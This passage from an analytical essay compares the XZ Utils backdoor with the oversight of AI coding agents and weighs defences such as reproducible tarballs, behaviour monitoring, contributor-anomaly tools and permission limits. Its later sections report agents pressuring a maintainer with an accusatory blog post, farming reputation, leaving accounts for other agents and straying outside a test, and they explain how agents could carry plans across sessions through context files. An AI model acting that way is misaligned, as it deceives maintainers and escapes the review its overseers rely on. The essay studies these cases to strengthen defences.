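The technique becomes more useful when it starts from the repository. PostgreSQL's developers have made their release tarball reproducible, so anyone can regenerate it from the repository and compare the result with the published one. If XZ had done this, the regenerated tarball would have contained Gnulib's clean file, and the comparison would have revealed the altered one. However, the project itself has to set this up, and a malicious maintainer has a strong reason not to.

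Under Malka's own proposal, a distribution would, without the project's help, compile XZ once from the tarball and once from the repository, then investigate if the results differed. This avoids most false alarms from harmless differences, because an extra manual page in the tarball, for example, shouldn't change the compiled library. The check would have exposed the backdoor in a Debian or Fedora package build, but probably not in NixOS, for which Malka designed it, because the backdoor did not install itself there.

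Signed records show who carried out each step of a release. The in-toto framework, for example, assigns every step, from writing the code to packaging it, to particular people and uses digital signatures to check that they did it. A transparency log is a public list of everything a project has published. If maintainers find a release in the log that they never made, they know somebody has stolen their signing key.

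These records are useful against intruders, but Jia Tan was an authorized maintainer and signed the bad tarballs with a valid key. Some US officials at the 2025 meeting summarized by Hamer and colleagues made a similar point about secure development rules, saying that a clean kitchen can still produce dangerous food. Lins and colleagues suggest a more informative record linking each release to an exact version of the source, so that anyone could rebuild the release and compare. They also suggest that projects create their tarballs automatically in CI, using instructions that reviewers can read in the repository.

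| Check | What it compares | What it would have done in XZ |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the tarball with the repository | Two sets of source files | Could have exposed the altered file, among many harmless differences |
| Building from the repository | Nothing | Given users a clean library without revealing the attack |
| Reproducible build from the tarball | Two compiled copies | **Certified the backdoored library** |
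| Reproducible tarball | The published tarball and a regenerated one | Exposed the altered file |
| Building from both sources | A library from the tarball and one from the repository | Exposed the backdoor in a Debian or RPM package build |
| Signatures and transparency logs | The release and the list of people allowed to make it | **Certified the backdoored release** |

None of these checks would have stopped the PHP backdoor or a hypocrite commit, because in both cases the harmful change goes into the repository and the release matches the repository.

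### Watching what a program does

Kokkonis and colleagues built Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors by running the software and recording which types of system call occur during each run. A program must make a system call to the operating system whenever it opens a file, starts another program or uses the network. If a backdoor in an image library runs an attacker's commands, for instance, it needs system calls that decoding an image does not.

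Lily compares a program before and after a change. It first runs the new version on inputs saved from earlier fuzzing, to establish which combinations of system calls are normal. Then it fuzzes the new version for ten minutes. If an input produces a combination outside the normal set, Lily runs the old version on the same input and raises an alarm only if the old version doesn't produce that combination.

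With the vsFTPd backdoor, for example, the fuzzer eventually tries a user name containing a smiley, and the infected version responds by waiting for a network connection and preparing to give the visitor a command shell. No normal login involves that combination of calls, and the old version doesn't produce it. Lily then traces the calls back to the source code. In this case, it narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven.

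Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 programs, running it 20 times on each change because fuzzing is partly random.

| | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Safe changes tested | 432 | 50 |
| Backdoored changes tested | 13 | 50 |
| Runs that detected the backdoor | 90% | 83% |
| False alarms on safe changes | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| False alarms if new behaviour were enough | 10% | 58% |
| False alarms if atypical behaviour were enough | 14% | 20% |

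The last two rows show why Lily requires both conditions. Releases contain a lot of new behaviour, so a tool that flagged all of it would block more than half of them. With both conditions, a project that makes 1,000 commits a year could expect about two false alarms. Forty of the 43 false alarms on releases came from two versions of the sound library libsndfile. Lily flagged both versions every time, so repeating the test would not have cleared them and a person would have had to check them.

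Lily found every backdoor in at least one of its 20 runs, but a project that ran it once per commit would miss about one backdoor in ten. The detection rate also varied by program. In the commit tests, it was 100% for six of the 13 programs and 65% for libsndfile.

XZ was not among the 13 programs. Three of the backdoors were real, from PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. The other ten were artificial and came from a collection the researchers had helped create. Most of the artificial ones run a command or access the user's files when they receive a secret value, which is the sort of behaviour Lily checks for. The detection rate for subtler backdoors could be much lower.

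Lily would probably have had difficulty detecting the XZ backdoor. The payload ran only commands signed with the attacker's private key, and a fuzzer has practically no chance of guessing a valid signature. Kokkonis and colleagues argue that code a fuzzer can't reach may attract attention, because developers get reports on which lines the fuzzer has missed. But XZ's payload was already compiled and hidden in a test file, so it had no source lines to appear in such a report.

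Lily can only check code that the fuzzer runs. Across 337 commits that changed code, the fuzzer reached an average of about 32% of the lines it could have covered, mostly because developers had not written the small programs that connect it to the rest of their software. Lily also can't find backdoors added before a project started using it. It is unlikely to detect a hypocrite commit, since a new use-after-free may cause no unusual system calls until someone exploits it.

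Still, Lily can help with all three kinds of failure. A plausible commit message doesn't affect its results, it runs the whole program instead of just the diff, and a distribution can use it on a release whose code never appeared in the repository. It takes some computing time and gives attackers a new target, the saved inputs from which it learns what is normal. When Kokkonis and colleagues assumed that an attacker had tampered with these inputs, detection fell to about half. A stricter mode restored detection, but false alarms rose to about 2.5% for commits and 18% for releases.

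Maintainers can often skip CI, so Kokkonis and colleagues propose that the site hosting the code run Lily as an independent service. This seems sensible given the XZ backdoor, because Jia Tan could change how Google's fuzzer tested the project just by asking.

### Looking for unusual contributors

Other tools mainly check who changed what, and when. *Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) presents one that applies seven rules without analyzing the code itself. The rules cover, for example, whether a commit touches sensitive files such as build settings, whether its author has worked on those files before, and how established the author is. The tool flags a commit that breaks enough of them.

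The tool flagged fewer than 5% of commits in 99 of 100 ordinary JavaScript projects. Its creators read the 34 commits it flagged in Angular.js, a framework for building websites, and found mostly routine updates to tools, settings and documentation. When they tried it on 15 projects that each had a known malicious commit, it found eight of those commits. The seven it missed all came from contributors who counted as trusted.

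Even eight out of 15 probably overstates how well the tool works, because the researchers had adjusted its settings on the same 15 projects. Thirteen of these had the same malware, which spreads from an infected developer's computer into the developer's own projects. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an attacker who joins a project deliberately.

Ganz, Ashraf and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Collaboration Graphs of Software Repositories*, tried to use more of a project's history. Their program builds a network linking developers to their commits and to the files and functions those commits changed. It learns what such networks normally look like and flags commits that don't fit, which in principle lets it connect changes that look harmless individually. It found 15 of 19 real malicious commits, while their own version of Anomalicious found 5.

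Six of those 15 were in repositories with only one commit, so the program had no history to learn from and no harmless commits to flag by mistake. The PHP backdoor is a more realistic test. The program found it among 390 commits from the month around the attack, but it also flagged 8.25% of the harmless ones. A maintainer would have had to read about 32 harmless commits to find the bad one.

The paper gives two overall false alarm rates, 10.75% when each project counts equally and 0.70% when each commit does. The first is high because the program flagged more than half of the commits in a few tiny projects. The second looks too low, because weighting the paper's own project-by-project rates by the number of commits gives about 2.3%.

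Judging people instead of commits reduces the number of alarms. Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, searched the records of XZ and 19 similar projects for two patterns that fitted Jia Tan. One was merging one's own unreviewed changes within two years of a first contribution. The other was writing more than 5% of a project's commits while active for less than 20% of its history. After Nealon excluded people who had started more than four years earlier, each search returned Jia Tan and three honest contributors.

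One honest contributor appeared in both lists and looked more suspicious than Jia Tan in the first. This person began merging their own changes after two months and did so 43 times, while Jia Tan began after ten months and did so 24 times. The honest contributor had become the project's main maintainer after meeting the previous one in person.

Nealon designed the searches around Jia Tan, so they predictably found him. They also flagged five honest people in total and no new attackers. Unusual newcomers are rarely attackers, because enthusiastic new maintainers also take over projects quickly. The first search flagged only three honest people among the 1,996 in the sample who had opened a pull request, but if that rate held across 200,000 contributors, it would flag about 300.

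In *Can You Trust the Commit?*, a talk about the two commit-based tools, Shree put the objection as "Anomaly is not maliciousness" and suggested using such signals only to decide where a person should look. That seems right for something like Nealon's lists, since checking four people across 20 important projects is feasible. It is less clear what a check of Jia Tan would have found in 2023. He had no employer or earlier history that anyone could confirm, but the same is true of many honest contributors who use pseudonyms, and Nealon warns against treating them as suspects.

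Welsh and colleagues looked for warning signs in XZ. Jia Tan changed about 132 lines per file on average, compared with 47 for Collin, and made the largest changes around the time of the backdoor. The malicious commits were also made at odd hours, but this is a weaker sign because Jia Tan had sometimes made harmless commits at such hours too. They present these findings as motivation for further research and don't measure false alarms. They compared only two people, one of them a known attacker, so many differences could look like warnings.

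### Checking who people are

A contributor's past commits are useful evidence only if that person made them. GitHub links commits to profiles using the email address in each commit. Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult*, studied about 50,000 important GitHub projects and found 573,043 addresses that a stranger could claim to take credit for someone else's past work. A tool that treats long-standing contributors as trustworthy could therefore be wrong about who they are.

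Contributors can prevent some impersonation by signing their commits with a private key. Holtgrave and colleagues found that 95.4% of users had never done so, and that 72.1% of projects had no signed commits at all. If PHP had required signatures in 2021, an attacker with only Rasmus Lerdorf's password could not have committed under his name. The rule would not have stopped Jia Tan, who could have signed every commit with a valid key created under that false name.

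Stopping attackers from using false identities would require checking who people are. Debian already does this for its package maintainers, who must meet existing members in person and show identification before the project accepts their keys. Lins and colleagues suggest that other projects could ask for official digital identification when they promote someone to maintainer. This would at least have forced whoever was behind Jia Tan to forge or borrow an identity, though a government could probably do that. Identity checks would also endanger some honest people, such as developers of privacy software in countries that punish such work.

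### Limiting what one person can do

A project can also assume any maintainer might be malicious and make sure nobody can do much damage alone. GitHub lets projects block changes to the main branch until someone other than the author has approved them. With this rule, Jia Tan would have needed Collin's approval for all eight malicious commits. But most of them contained binary files that Collin could not have read, and he had already let the faulty Landlock check through, so he might well have approved them too.

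The rule also depends on the approver being trustworthy. Jia Tan could have approved anything that came from the Hans Jansen account. If the same people controlled both accounts, they could have approved their own changes without breaking the rule. Guarding against this requires two trustworthy approvers in addition to the author, which is more people than XZ had. Nealon found 40 people in the 20 projects who had merged at least one of their own pull requests without review, so even important projects often merge changes that no second person has checked.

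Reviewing commits doesn't check what goes into the release tarball. A project can address this by having different people merge changes and make releases. If Collin had kept making XZ's tarballs himself, Jia Tan would have had to commit the trigger to the repository, where it would at least have appeared in a diff. This rule takes less work than reviewing every change, because releases are much rarer than commits, but it would still have taken some of Collin's time, which was already short.

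The Tor network relies on a small group of people whom its community knows personally. They run the servers that decide which computers belong to the network, and each decision needs a majority. This protects against one bad member, but few hobby projects could find that many trusted people.

A rule against binary files would have addressed the payload itself. Lins and colleagues recommend storing the commands that create a test file, rather than the file, and running them just before the tests. A reviewer could then read how a "corrupt" file had become corrupt. This would have been a lot of work for XZ, because many of the old test files were made by hand and some useful samples from real users can't be recreated with a short program. It would be easier to keep the test files out of the build that makes the finished library, since that build has no legitimate reason to read them.

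Most of these rules take time that volunteers don't have. Lins and colleagues argue that paid maintainers could do more reviewing, would feel less pressure to hand sensitive tasks to people they can't fully trust, and would be harder to bribe. They also suggest that companies lend developers to projects that need help. Money might have made Collin less dependent on Jia Tan, but it wouldn't have helped him judge whom to trust. A paid maintainer who works alone also still has nobody to check their releases.

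### What has changed since 2024

Arch Linux's switch to building XZ from the repository is one of several attempts to close the gap between tarballs and repositories. PostgreSQL had reproducible tarballs by March 2025. By then a NixOS contributor had also proposed automatically comparing tarballs with GitHub's copies, though Malka thought this would produce too many innocent differences to work. Nealon mentions backseat-signed, a tool written in response to the XZ backdoor that helps people verify the chain from a project's source code to a distribution's package.

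At the July 2025 meeting, US officials told Hamer and colleagues that organizations were adopting builds isolated from the rest of the machine, and that some now check the identity of every open-source maintainer whose work they use. The officials valued in-toto's signed records but gave the tool as an example of one that exists but isn't usable. They also said that Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security work, had successfully helped the Apache Airflow project examine the code it depends on.

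Governments have been less consistent. A 2025 American executive order required companies that sell software to the government to supply machine-readable records of how they made it. A second order withdrew the requirement within months because officials had not thought it through. An older form, on which companies declare that they develop software securely, remained in use. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes security requirements on software manufacturers.

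It is hard to say whether any of this has prevented an attack. Backdoors like the one in XZ are so rare that a project could go years without one whether or not it had improved its defences. The closest thing to a later test is the AI agent's pull request of July 2026, where the safeguards that worked were old ones: a suspicious reader and a maintainer who had to approve the change.

Some users wait before installing new releases. The JavaScript package manager pnpm has added a setting that ignores releases until they reach a chosen age, and participants at the July meeting described delays of a day to several weeks. This works well against malicious packages that somebody detects within hours. But the first bad version of XZ was public for 34 days before Freund's announcement, so most of these delays would have ended before the backdoor was revealed. Freund found it only because he was already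 running the new version, so waiting protects users only if others install new releases sooner.

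## Reviewing AI coding agents one change at a time

Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, cited in Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). AI coding agents usually submit their work as pull requests, and people or other AI systems approve these one at a time, much as Collin approved Jia Tan's early patches. XZ Utils is a warning about this arrangement, but the comparison only partly holds, because a company can watch and restrict its own agents far more closely than a maintainer can watch and restrict a volunteer.

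### Who reads what agents write

An Anthropic study of how people used its coding agent up to April 2026 reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's prospectus, published a few months later, puts the increase at more than 45 times. Montoro notes that Anthropic doesn't specify what counts as a contribution, so part of the jump may come from a different way of counting.

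Suppose a colleague needed half an hour to read an engineer's daily code carefully in 2024. At eight times the volume, this would take four hours, and at 45 times, more than 22. Reviewers have to skim, skip some changes or give the reading to a machine. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests to public projects from the AIDev dataset. They found no recorded review for 61% of them. Only AI systems had reviewed another 23%, and at least one human had reviewed the remaining 16%.

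These figures sound alarming, but people's pull requests fare much the same in the same repositories. The counts that Duma and colleagues give for repositories with both kinds work out as follows:

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the other repositories, which had no human pull requests to compare, 74% of the agents' pull requests had no review. The 61% may therefore reflect how those projects work more than how people treat agents.

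Reviewers do comment differently on agents' pull requests than on people's. In the full sample, about 28% of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI agent, and another 7% concerned other automated tools. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, commands to AI agents made up 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests and less than 2% on people's. Many of the remaining comments just say "thanks" or approve the change, so they aren't all evidence of careful reading. But the developer who gave the agent its task may have read the code without leaving a comment.

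That developer is often the only reader. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that nobody else had examined 40.1% of agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% of people's. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. The developer is partly independent, because they didn't write the code and may notice something unexpected in it, but they also asked for the change and want it to work.

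In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests that Agarwal and colleagues studied had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the 14% they found for human pull requests, although projects still merged agents' changes several times faster than people's.

### AI systems that review first

Anthropic and OpenAI each now have an AI system read nearly every proposed change. OpenAI's reviewer is a version of its coding agent, Codex. By October 2025 it was also reading more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

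Earlier AI reviewers mostly received the diff and perhaps a little surrounding code. Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than it had with the diff alone. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further. According to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, the company's reviewer also examines each change in the context of the full codebase.

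This makes per-change review much broader. To notice the bug in the MDIO bus fix, a reviewer had to find a clean-up function outside the diff. A busy person will rarely look for one, but an automated reviewer can do so every time. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes how an automated reviewer, while checking a change to the storage software TrueNAS, found that an older bug in neighbouring code was silently wiping stored encryption keys.

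Neither company has published a proper false alarm rate. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. OpenAI reports that authors change their code after 53% of comments on human-written pull requests and 46% of comments on those written entirely by Codex. The other comments weren't all false alarms, because an author can agree there is a problem and decide not to fix it. For either system, the real rate could be well above 1% and well below half.

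Missed bugs are harder to count. Anthropic tested its reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, a difficult sample because these bugs had already got past very good engineers. Trębacz and colleagues measured how many problems their reviewer found from a list that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, so the test could not count bugs that both reviewers missed.

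OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so the reviewer may overlook the kinds of mistakes the model tends to make. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing how often the reviewer usefully identifies problems in Codex's code and in people's code. They consider the results similar enough to be reassuring. But a bug the reviewer can't detect isn't counted in either case, so the comparison could miss the problem they are worried about.

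All these measurements concern ordinary bugs. They don't show how often an AI reviewer would catch code that somebody had deliberately hidden, and OpenAI's reviewer has a feature that could make this harder. Developers stop using a tool that interrupts them too often, so it makes a comment only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

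Suppose there is a 0.03% chance that an unreadable test file is part of an attack, that a developer needs ten minutes to check a warning about it, and that the patience lost to a false alarm is equivalent to another five minutes. The warning is worth making only if catching an attack would save more than about 830 hours of work. Catching a backdoor in sshd would save far more than that, so the warning is worth making by this formula. But developers would get more than 3,000 false warnings for each real one, and most would probably turn the tool off long before the real one arrived.

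Even good comments may make little difference to what a project accepts. Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, rated 7,416 comments by AI reviewers and other bots on 4,532 agent pull requests. Relevance, clarity and conciseness had no meaningful association with whether or how quickly projects accepted the changes. This is only weak evidence that people ignore the comments, because a useful comment can lead to a rejection, or to a correction and then a merge.

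### Where the comparison with XZ holds

People still review agents' changes mostly by looking at the changes themselves. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, searched 92,042 human review comments on agents' pull requests for the names of existing functions, files and other items outside the change, and found them in only 6.5% of the comments. The real figure is higher, because the search missed many references and reviewers can look at other code without mentioning it. Farrag found a similar pattern for people's pull requests, with such references somewhat more common in larger projects. Reviewers don't seem to check less of the surrounding code when the change comes from an agent, but agents are sending them far more code.

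Agents also write tests and edit build scripts, which is where Jia Tan hid the payload and its trigger. When an agent submits a change with 300 lines of new tests, their passing is limited evidence, because the agent chose what to test. Build scripts are even harder to check. Participants at the industry meeting summarized by Lin and colleagues pointed out that call graph analysis, which traces calls between functions, doesn't work on build scripts. They added that developers rarely consider restricting what individual parts of a build can do.

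Kumar and Ens's pressure on Collin took several accounts and a few months, but an AI agent can produce similar pressure in an afternoon. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, closed a pull request from an AI agent. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

Reviewers also check contributors with a good record less closely, and did so long before coding agents existed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2014 analysis of 659,501 pull requests, in which a contributor's past interactions with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did.

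The best evidence that people review agents' code less carefully over time comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). The study compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests during seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, yet reviewers' latest reviews had 22% fewer comments on the code than their first ones. Yu and colleagues think reviewers inspected agents' code less as they got used to it and their queues grew.

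The agents may have improved, which Yu and colleagues could not measure. Yu and colleagues argue that people with well-founded trust would approve more changes but inspect them as thoroughly as before. That may be true, but comments are a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer who reads every line of better code will still find less to comment on. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same rise in approvals for agents' pull requests but not for people's, so reviewers probably hadn't become more lenient in general. But the paper uses the same dataset, so it isn't independent confirmation, and it can't rule out that the agents improved.

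Agarwal and colleagues see a conflict between this result and their own finding that fewer agent changes go unreviewed. Both could be true if more changes now get a human reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely.

### What an employer can do that Collin could not

Collin could see Jia Tan's emails, chat messages and commits, but not the work that went into them. A company can record every file its agent opens, every command it runs and, in many cases, its written reasoning. If the agent adds a binary test file, the log will include the commands that made it. Jia Tan never had to show how the malicious test files were made. However, someone has to read the logs, which can be much longer than the code. AISI had logs of the July 2026 attack but discovered it through an alert about network traffic.

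A company can also limit an agent's permissions without losing its help. Collin had little time and needed somebody to share the work of making releases, but a company can let an agent write code while a separate system builds the releases. It can also deny the agent access to the CI settings.

In practice, people loosen such limits because they find them annoying. OpenAI lists several ways this happens with Codex, which normally must ask before acting outside a restricted environment. Some users switch the restrictions off. A sizable minority at OpenAI allow every command that begins with "python", and a Python program can do nearly everything its user can. Others approve requests without fully understanding them.

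OpenAI's Auto-review uses a second AI agent, instead of the user, to decide on Codex's requests for approval. OpenAI reports that Codex then stops for human approval about 200 times less often, and that the second agent approves around 99% of the requests it reviews. Most of those requests may well be harmless, but a much too lenient reviewer would also approve 99%. OpenAI says that Auto-review did well in separate tests with dangerous actions, which is better evidence than the approval rate.

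Companies can also repeat parts of an agent's work. They can discard everything it has compiled, rebuild the software from the committed source on a clean machine, and have a different model write a second set of tests. Rerunning the whole task is less informative, since the agent would probably write somewhat different code for innocent reasons.

The XZ attack also required somebody to pursue a plan for more than two years. Many agents begin each session with no memory of the last, so an agent that added half a backdoor in one session would not remember to add the rest in the next. This is a serious obstacle to a slow attack, but an agent can leave instructions for later sessions if it can edit the context files that many repositories use to describe the project's conventions to agents. One of AISI's agents similarly left accounts that others then used. Reviewers should therefore treat changes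 to context files as seriously as changes to build scripts. An agent also needs no memory to complete a flaw that is already half present in the code.

Most faults in agents' code are probably mistakes, as were most of those in the University of Minnesota's patches. Per-change review works better against mistakes than against attacks, because nobody has deliberately put a mistake where it is hardest to see. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a fault that one reviewer overlooks may turn up in hundreds of other projects.

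Outsiders can't inspect a company's private code as Freund inspected XZ's, so in that respect the company's agents are harder to check than Jia Tan was. Participants at the government meeting that Hamer and colleagues summarized noted that users of proprietary software have to trust the vendor instead.

### What a good record means for a model

On 1 February 2026, a GitHub profile named Kai Gritun appeared. Within days the account had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, and 22 projects had accepted a total of 23 commits, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). Nothing on the profile identified Kai Gritun as an AI agent. Nolan Lawson, who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB and works for the security company Socket, found out because the agent emailed him. It introduced itself as autonomous, mentioned its merged pull requests in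 another project, and offered to "start small to prove quality".

Socket called this reputation farming, meaning activity intended to make an account look trustworthy. It found nothing malicious in the changes and acknowledged that they had improved the projects. The account also advertised paid help with OpenClaw, a platform for personal AI agents, so its operator may only have wanted customers. Socket worried that an agent might now build a reputation much faster than Jia Tan, who had needed years.

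Kai Gritun's 23 commits in 22 projects average about one per project, and Jia Tan needed many more than that in a single project before Collin granted commit access. Kai Gritun had gained a public profile but, as far as anyone has reported, no power in any of the projects. That profile can still impress other maintainers, and the email to Lawson used it for that purpose. A more patient agent could also contribute useful work to dozens of small projects at once, and would need only one overworked maintainer to give it commit access.

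GitHub's newer limits would hardly have slowed the Kai Gritun account down. Since June 2026, maintainers have been able to cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open in their repository (Chiang, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, 2026), but Kai Gritun opened only about one pull request per repository. In October, GitHub added optional exemptions for accounts above a certain age and for people with enough merged pull requests in the repository. These exemptions are a sensible way to spare regular contributors, but a patient attacker can also qualify for them.

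Few projects ban agents' work. Chiang cites a list of 221 large or important projects with AI policies, and 24 of them ban AI-generated contributions. Most of the others accept them on conditions such as disclosure or human review. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same general pattern. A disclosure rule works only if the agent's operator follows it. Lawson learned from Kai Gritun's own email that it was an AI agent.

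A person's good record helps reviewers judge that person's next change. A record tied to an agent's account name is less reliable, because the operator can replace the model overnight or give it different instructions. It makes more sense to tie the record to a particular version of the model, together with its instructions and permissions.

Counted this way, a model can have a much longer record than any human contributor, because thousands of copies add to it at once. If the true rate of malicious changes is *p*, the probability of finding none in *n* independent changes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A company that thoroughly checked 10,000 changes and found none malicious could therefore be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.03%. But the copies also do a great deal of work, and a rate of 0.03% would mean 300 malicious changes in a million.

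The calculation assumes that the checks would have found any malicious change and that future tasks will resemble past ones. The second assumption is doubtful. In AISI's July test, about four in five of Mythos 5's runs stayed within the exercise, and the wrong instructions probably contributed to some of the others. Copies of a model are likely to react similarly to the same unusual situation, so a company might see no failures for months and then many in one day.

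Penalties also work differently for agents. A practitioner at the industry meeting suggested them to deter people from submitting malicious commits. Someone who has spent two years earning commit access has a lot to lose, but an agent can start again under another name, and AISI reports that the agent in July considered doing this. Penalties would have to fall on whoever runs the agent, which is straightforward for a company's own agents but difficult for an anonymous GitHub account.

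### Better reviewers, wider checks or fewer permissions

Developers disagree about how much to rely on review. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to help analyze 3,100 articles and Reddit threads, mostly to map the arguments rather than settle them. Some writers thought AI systems could take over review completely, while others worried that people would stop understanding their own software. From these accounts, Agarwal and colleagues developed a theory that the outcome depends on the team's expertise and how it organizes review, as well as on AI.

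The case for keeping per-change review and improving the reviewers is stronger than it was a few years ago. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that got substantive comments rose from 16% before it introduced its AI reviewer to 54% by March 2026. The average review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25. In one case, the reviewer flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped a service from authenticating its users, and the engineer said they would not have caught it. Anthropic still leaves approval to a person. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean AI review as a guarantee, in which case a better reviewer could lead people to read less.

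But XZ's altered build script never appeared in a pull request, so even a capable reviewer of pull requests would not have seen it. Supporters of wider checks want to compare releases with the repository, test how the whole program behaves, and keep verifiable records of where code came from. Eugene Neelou of the security company Wallarm told CSO Online that projects should rely on such controls instead of assumptions about a contributor's intent. These checks take work and raise false alarms, as the tests of Lily showed. A company that runs its own build system can do this work more easily than Collin could, and can check every release without asking anyone outside.

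Others prioritize permissions. Chiang argues that supply chain attacks mostly come through accounts that projects already trust, and that open-source projects lack both the capacity to review changes and good management of permissions. The cases support the point about permissions. Jia Tan and the PHP attacker could both add code without approval, while the July agent, which needed approval, failed. A company that runs its own agents can also easily keep them from approving their own changes, editing CI settings or publishing releases, provided that frustrated employees don't undo the restrictions.

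These limits look like the best place to start because they force an agent's work through whatever checks the company has, but they can't replace those checks. An agent that may only propose changes can still propose the line that freed the MDIO bus twice, and comparing the release with the repository would reveal nothing wrong. A reviewer that reads the surrounding code every time has the best chance of catching that line, but the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic don't show how often their reviewers would flag it.
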